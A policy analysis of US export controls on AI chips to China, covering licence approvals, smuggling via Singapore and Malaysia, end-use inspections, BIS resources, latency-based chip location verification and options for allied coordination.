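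The US government had approved the sale of far more chips than Nvidia delivered. Licensing records that Mast published on 19 November show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). The approvals took six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

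The policy is still in place, but Nvidia has stopped using it. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met two days later without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

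### Why should allies pay for a rule that Washington relaxes?

A sceptical minister in Canberra or Kuala Lumpur could make a strong case that helping to catch smugglers would put their country's exports at risk to protect a trade restriction while the United States makes money from exceptions to it. In six months, the United States approved more than six times as many chips for China as the median estimate of the number smuggled there in 2024. It charges a 25% tariff on the approved chips as they pass through the country, which would raise about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales.

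Park argues that uncertain signals like these make it harder to keep allies committed, and that the United States should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, former American officials are concerned that Washington now negotiates over national security controls in return for trade concessions or revenue, when it used to refuse Beijing's attempts to negotiate over them.

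The administration's defenders can answer that the most advanced chips remain barred. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, and the gap will widen as Nvidia releases new generations. Allied customs officers would mostly be looking for Blackwell servers. Sending those to China requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

That answer works better for enforcement than for policy. Smuggling Blackwell chips is illegal whatever happens to the H200, so helping to stop it is worthwhile. But large numbers can make up for weaker chips. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would have the combined TPP of about 386,000 B200s. In *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, considers even last summer's small sales a serious risk.

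The US limit on which chips can be sold to China has also changed quickly. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, and nine months later it was considering applications for a chip more than six times as powerful. An ally has no assurance that Washington won't consider applications for the B200 next.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress oversight of advanced chip sales to China, similar to its oversight of arms sales since 1976. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite opposition in the White House (Roll Call (2026)). A law would be harder to reverse before a summit than a BIS policy, so it might do more to persuade allies than another declaration.

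### When is one country's restraint worth little?

Even a government that trusts Washington may hesitate to join if other countries stay out. Suppose smugglers want to send 100,000 chips a year to China through three hubs that can each handle 60,000.

| Hubs that enforce the controls | Capacity still open | Chips that reach China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| One | 120,000 | 100,000 |
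| Two | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

A hub that acts alone stops no chips, because the other two can handle all the traffic. Suppose enforcement costs each hub $100 million a year, and each hub gains $20 million for every 10,000 chips the group stops. A hub that acts alone loses $100 million. If two act, they stop 40,000 chips, and each still has a net loss of $20 million. If all three act, each gains $200 million and ends up $100 million ahead.

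So no government wants to join first, but once all three have joined, each would rather stay. The governments could solve this by promising to act only if the others do. That would be harder if enforcement cost $130 million, because the third hub would then do better by staying out and benefiting from the other two's enforcement. It would also be harder if a fourth hub opened, because 60,000 chips would get through again and the three that had joined would each be $20 million worse off than if none had.

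Singapore and Malaysia probably put no value on keeping chips from China, so Washington would have to offer them the $20 million worth of benefits through easier licences or lower tariffs.

The example fits Singapore's trading companies and Malaysia's ports best, because smugglers can replace them most easily. But it assumes that the hubs offer alternative routes. In Singapore's server fraud case, they were two stops on the same route, so either country could have blocked it without the other's help.

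In the EU, how well export controls on older lithography machines work depends on other governments, because Japan's Nikon makes these machines too. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch refusal to license them works whatever other governments do.

The UK, Canada and Australia would lose little by controlling finished chips alone, because little diversion is known to pass through them. Doing so would keep smugglers from moving there later. American law also makes honest sellers less likely to lose orders to foreign competitors, since a Japanese or Taiwanese company can't lawfully fill an order that a British one refuses.

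| Jurisdiction | Main cost of joining chip controls | What Washington could offer | Does the benefit depend on others joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Retaliation against its manufacturers | A promise not to override its equipment controls | For older lithography machines, but not for the newest |
| UK | Retaliation and fewer Chinese data centre customers | Equal treatment for its cloud companies in Southeast Asia | Only slightly |
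| Canada | Retaliation against farm exports | Lower tariffs | Only slightly |
| Australia | Retaliation against exports that China can replace | Equal treatment for its cloud companies in Southeast Asia | Only slightly |
| Singapore | Giving up its refusal to enforce unilateral controls | Relief from chip licences and an equipment exemption | Yes, especially for trading companies |
| Malaysia | Chinese tenants and investment | The same as Singapore | Yes for its ports, less for its data centres |

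Each of the six governments' exposure to retaliation depends partly on what the others do. China could tolerate losing canola imports from Canada alone, and Australia's barley growers could sell to countries outside the dispute. If several governments introduced the same controls on the same day, China would have to punish all of them, which would do more harm to its own economy, or single one out and explain why. The governments could reduce their exposure further by writing controls that don't name China, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023.

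## Could better checks do the work of a wider coalition?

Governments can find out that a server is missing without a common control list if they have records showing where it should be and some way to check that it is there. Better checks could therefore replace part of what a coalition would do, but not the work of local police and courts, because only they can seize the server or arrest whoever moved it.

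### Visiting the servers

American officials visit foreign buyers before and after shipments, in what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. Specialists search export records for risky shipments, then notify the host government or the company. An officer visits, checks whether the goods are there and being used as declared, and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A bad rating should put the company on an internal watch list, so officials look harder at its later licence applications.

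In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. A check was usually unverified because the company wouldn't cooperate or because officers couldn't find it or the goods. A favourable rating shows only that the officer was satisfied that day, and advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Follow-up was also poor, and in one case BIS took 706 days to add a company to the watch list.

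A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or about one for every 10,000 exports. BIS managers learned only from the auditors that nobody had carried out 23 approved checks from 2020 to 2024.

The one-in-10,000 figure makes the task look harder than it is, because most exports are harmless and AI servers are concentrated in relatively few buildings. Malaysia had about 56 data centres operating in late November 2026, so a team that inspected one a week could visit them all in just over a year.

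The team wouldn't have to examine every server either. Suppose a company should have 1,000 servers and 250 are missing. If inspectors pick ten serial numbers at random from the seller's records, the chance that all ten servers are present is:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

Inspectors would therefore have about a 94% chance of finding a gap, but only if they choose the servers themselves and check more than the labels, which a smuggler can move to other machines. Modern Nvidia chips can prove their identity with a built-in cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a label.

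Visits are less useful against a trading company that has already resold its servers, and they don't show who is using a chip remotely. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that companies could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

### How many inspectors does the United States have?

BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). A year later the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

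The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page describes one regional office for Southeast Asia, in Singapore, which covers eight countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Australia. The page doesn't give the number of staff, but even if a fifth of the 25 officials worked there, the whole region would have only five.

The budget figures below come from Kessler, from Mondaq and from Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the agency's enforcement chief.

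| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| BIS total budget | About $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |

The last column shows the president's request, and Congress may grant less. For 2026 he requested $303 million for the whole agency and Congress approved $235 million, a rise of 23% on the previous year. BIS would also need time to hire more inspectors. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, notes that BIS last made a workforce plan for the whole agency in 2016. And the host governments would have to accept the extra officers.

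### Matching company and customs records

Inspectors need a list to check against, and sellers, customs authorities and banks each hold part of it. If a company sold a server for use in Johor but the server never appears in Malaysian import records, it is worth investigating.

Better checks would require sellers to report serial numbers and governments to compare the records. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, suggests a central chip registry, which would give everyone the same starting list. A registry would reveal large gaps in the records and new companies with suspiciously large orders, but it would miss servers that an exporter describes as ordinary computers unless someone inspected the shipment.

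The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK have already done something similar with exports to Russia. In July 2023 they agreed on a list of 38 types of goods that Russia wanted for its weapons, and they later extended it to 50. Customs officers in several countries could then watch for the same goods. AI servers are harder to spot because they share tariff codes with ordinary computers, so customs authorities would need a separate code or an extra line on the declaration.

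The United States and its partners also have to share records with each other. Malaysia has asked Washington who imports Nvidia chips, and Singapore's police asked for American help with a server maker's records and got little. In November Malaysia said it was working with the United States and Singapore against smuggling, Teoh reports. A written agreement could make this cooperation more useful by naming an office in each country and setting a deadline for replies. It couldn't override American grand jury secrecy rules, but server makers could agree to give their sales records directly to foreign police.

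### Identifying customers

Cloud companies and data centres can check customers much as banks do, by asking who owns them and comparing the answer with company registers. Avellar suggests that sellers also use software to search public filings for links to restricted companies. These checks catch owners who appear in a public record, but work less well against a front company whose registered owner is a stand-in. A check before the sale also won't detect a later change of user.

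The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires such checks under its November 2026 rule. If a host government required the same records under its own law, its officials could inspect them without American help.

Checking the direct customer isn't enough. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If that is right, YTL could have identified its tenant correctly without learning that Alibaba was using the chips. The tenant would have to identify its own customers too.

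### Making sellers responsible

Server makers and resellers could be required to confirm, some months after delivery, that the servers are still where the buyer promised to keep them. They could refuse repairs and software support for any that have disappeared. American rules already require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise. A similar rule could require sellers to treat a large order from a new trading company as suspect until the buyer proves it has a data centre.

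Fines give established companies a reason to take such duties seriously. The usual maximum under American export law is twice the value of the sale. If a server maker earns 10% on an illegal sale, it loses money on average once investigators catch more than one such sale in 20:

0.05 × 200% = 10%

In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum penalty, $252 million, over equipment that went to a blacklisted company. Peters wants a higher maximum, but that would do little to deter a reseller with no assets. Companies also have an incentive to believe a lucrative customer. Avellar suggests independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

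### How can a chip show where it is?

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a smuggling route, but officials have to know which shipments to track, and smugglers can find the devices when they repack the servers.

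A more systematic method uses the chip itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how it works. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message, or ping, to the chip. The chip sends back a reply signed with its own key, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

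maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Johor gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Johor, so the chip can't be in China. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is on its own, because the chip could be in China or on a bad connection in Malaysia.

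The test is less conclusive near China's borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip is not in China. The test also cannot locate a chip that is in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet. Investigators can follow up when a chip stops replying, but some chips will stop because they have broken.

Transformer reports that IAPS estimates a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the extra $179 million BIS wants for enforcement. But someone would also have to run the system and investigate the alerts.

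CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the cost feasible but not trivial. It favours a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects the system to raise smugglers' costs but says that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. This qualified support seems right. The method is good at clearing honest buyers cheaply, which leaves inspectors more time to check the others.

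### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a condition of exporting chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga introduced a House version. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee accepted site audits and pings, as well as certificates from American companies that control their own chips. An August draft, House Rules Committee (2025), would have required location verification within a year of the law's passage for chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

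The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It is now part of the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet held the final votes on that bill as of 9 December.

In the month the committee approved the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this, but its later actions support Foster's account.

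On 30 November Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a useful start, but BIS approved almost nine times as many for sale to China in six months. The announced requirement also doesn't cover trading companies that buy servers to resell.

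Nvidia has an interest in finding few problems among its own customers. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run any official system, partly to avoid such conflicts.

### Backdoors, privacy and sovereignty

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that built-in location checks would give hackers new weaknesses to exploit, including in allied countries that use American chips. Nvidia has said that chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or other features that limit how a chip works. Pings don't need any of these features because they use an identity check that modern chips already have, though any new software that connects to the internet needs testing.

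Pings reveal little about a customer's work because they don't read the data on the chip. Software that also monitors performance, such as Fleet Intelligence, could reveal more, so an official system should collect only the chip's identity, the delay and the time.

Sovereignty is a harder problem, because a system run from the United States would give American officials a rough map of the AI chips in other countries, perhaps including those in government data centres. Host governments might accept this more easily if they received the same data and could run the landmarks on their territory. The shared data would also give Malaysia much of the chip register it lacks.

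Some critics fear that tracking would drive buyers to Chinese chips, though China has few to export for now. Supporters expect the opposite, because Washington could approve more sales if it could check where the chips went. Neither side can be sure until a system is running. Tech Policy Press raises a separate problem, that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can't show who is using a chip, so they would do nothing about rented computing without customer checks.

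### Would these measures have caught the known failures?

In the Super Micro case, the inspectors came late and the defendants allegedly tried to deceive them. If every new chip had been required to reply to a ping from its declared site within 30 days of delivery, servers that went straight to China would have missed the deadline. Some of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly left in about three weeks might still have got through. But Company-1 allegedly bought servers for two years, so an early warning could have stopped many later orders.

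The smugglers could have installed the servers, waited for the first ping and then moved them. That would have taken time and data centre space, and the chips would later have stopped responding to pings. An alert would also have been useless if only the server maker received it and a senior employee ignored it, so BIS and the host government should get it too.

Better technology would have helped the inquiry in Singapore less, because the police needed sales records to prove who had lied, and a map of missing chips doesn't include those. If the alerts had gone only to Washington, the police might have had to request those records too.

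### Comparing three designs

Checks can support several kinds of agreement, including a binding regime among many states. Just Security's proposed successor to CoCom comes closest to this, although it would be a small, voluntary group and would start with chipmaking equipment. Singapore's government is seeking a bilateral arrangement for "trusted access" to chips, and the Trump administration has used trade deals with Taiwan and Malaysia to get promises on export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act prefer American controls backed by technical verification.

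| | Binding regime | Bilateral access agreements | US licensing with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably years | Months to sign, sometimes much longer to take effect | Days for a rule, perhaps a year for location checks |
| Coverage | Goods, brokers and local enforcement, but only in member states | Whatever each government accepts | American-designed chips worldwide, but no local police powers |
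| Cost to partners | High, including the risk of Chinese retaliation | Moderate, with easier access to chips in return | Delays for local companies and some loss of sovereignty |
| Resistance to rerouting | Good between members, poor outside | Poor unless many countries sign | Poor for a short list of countries, better if every exported chip is checked |

If it existed, the binding regime would do the most to stop diversion, because it would make diversion a crime in every member state. Neither American licences nor location checks can do that. But even adding an item to the existing Wassenaar list can take three years, and Singapore and Malaysia have little reason to accept a regime aimed at China.

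Washington can act much faster alone. BIS filed its five-country rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. But in early 2025 BIS told its staff to suspend all licence processing, and the pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Location checks could reduce the need for licences if Washington let buyers who passed the checks skip the queue.

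Location checks would also deal with rerouting better than a list of countries can. Someone who moves an order from Malaysia to the Philippines escapes the five-country rule, but a chip that has to reply from its declared site is equally hard to hide in either country. The requirement would lose this advantage if it covered only the five countries, or only neoclouds.

Bilateral agreements would be most useful after an alert. Singapore could promise to send an inspector within a week and obtain the company's bank records, and Washington could promise to hand over the seller's records just as quickly. Malaysia could make the same promise as Singapore and use its export permit rule against anyone who sent a server abroad without a permit. Singapore and Malaysia would have a reason to agree if honest companies got their chips sooner, and Washington could start with these two countries without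 waiting for the other four jurisdictions.
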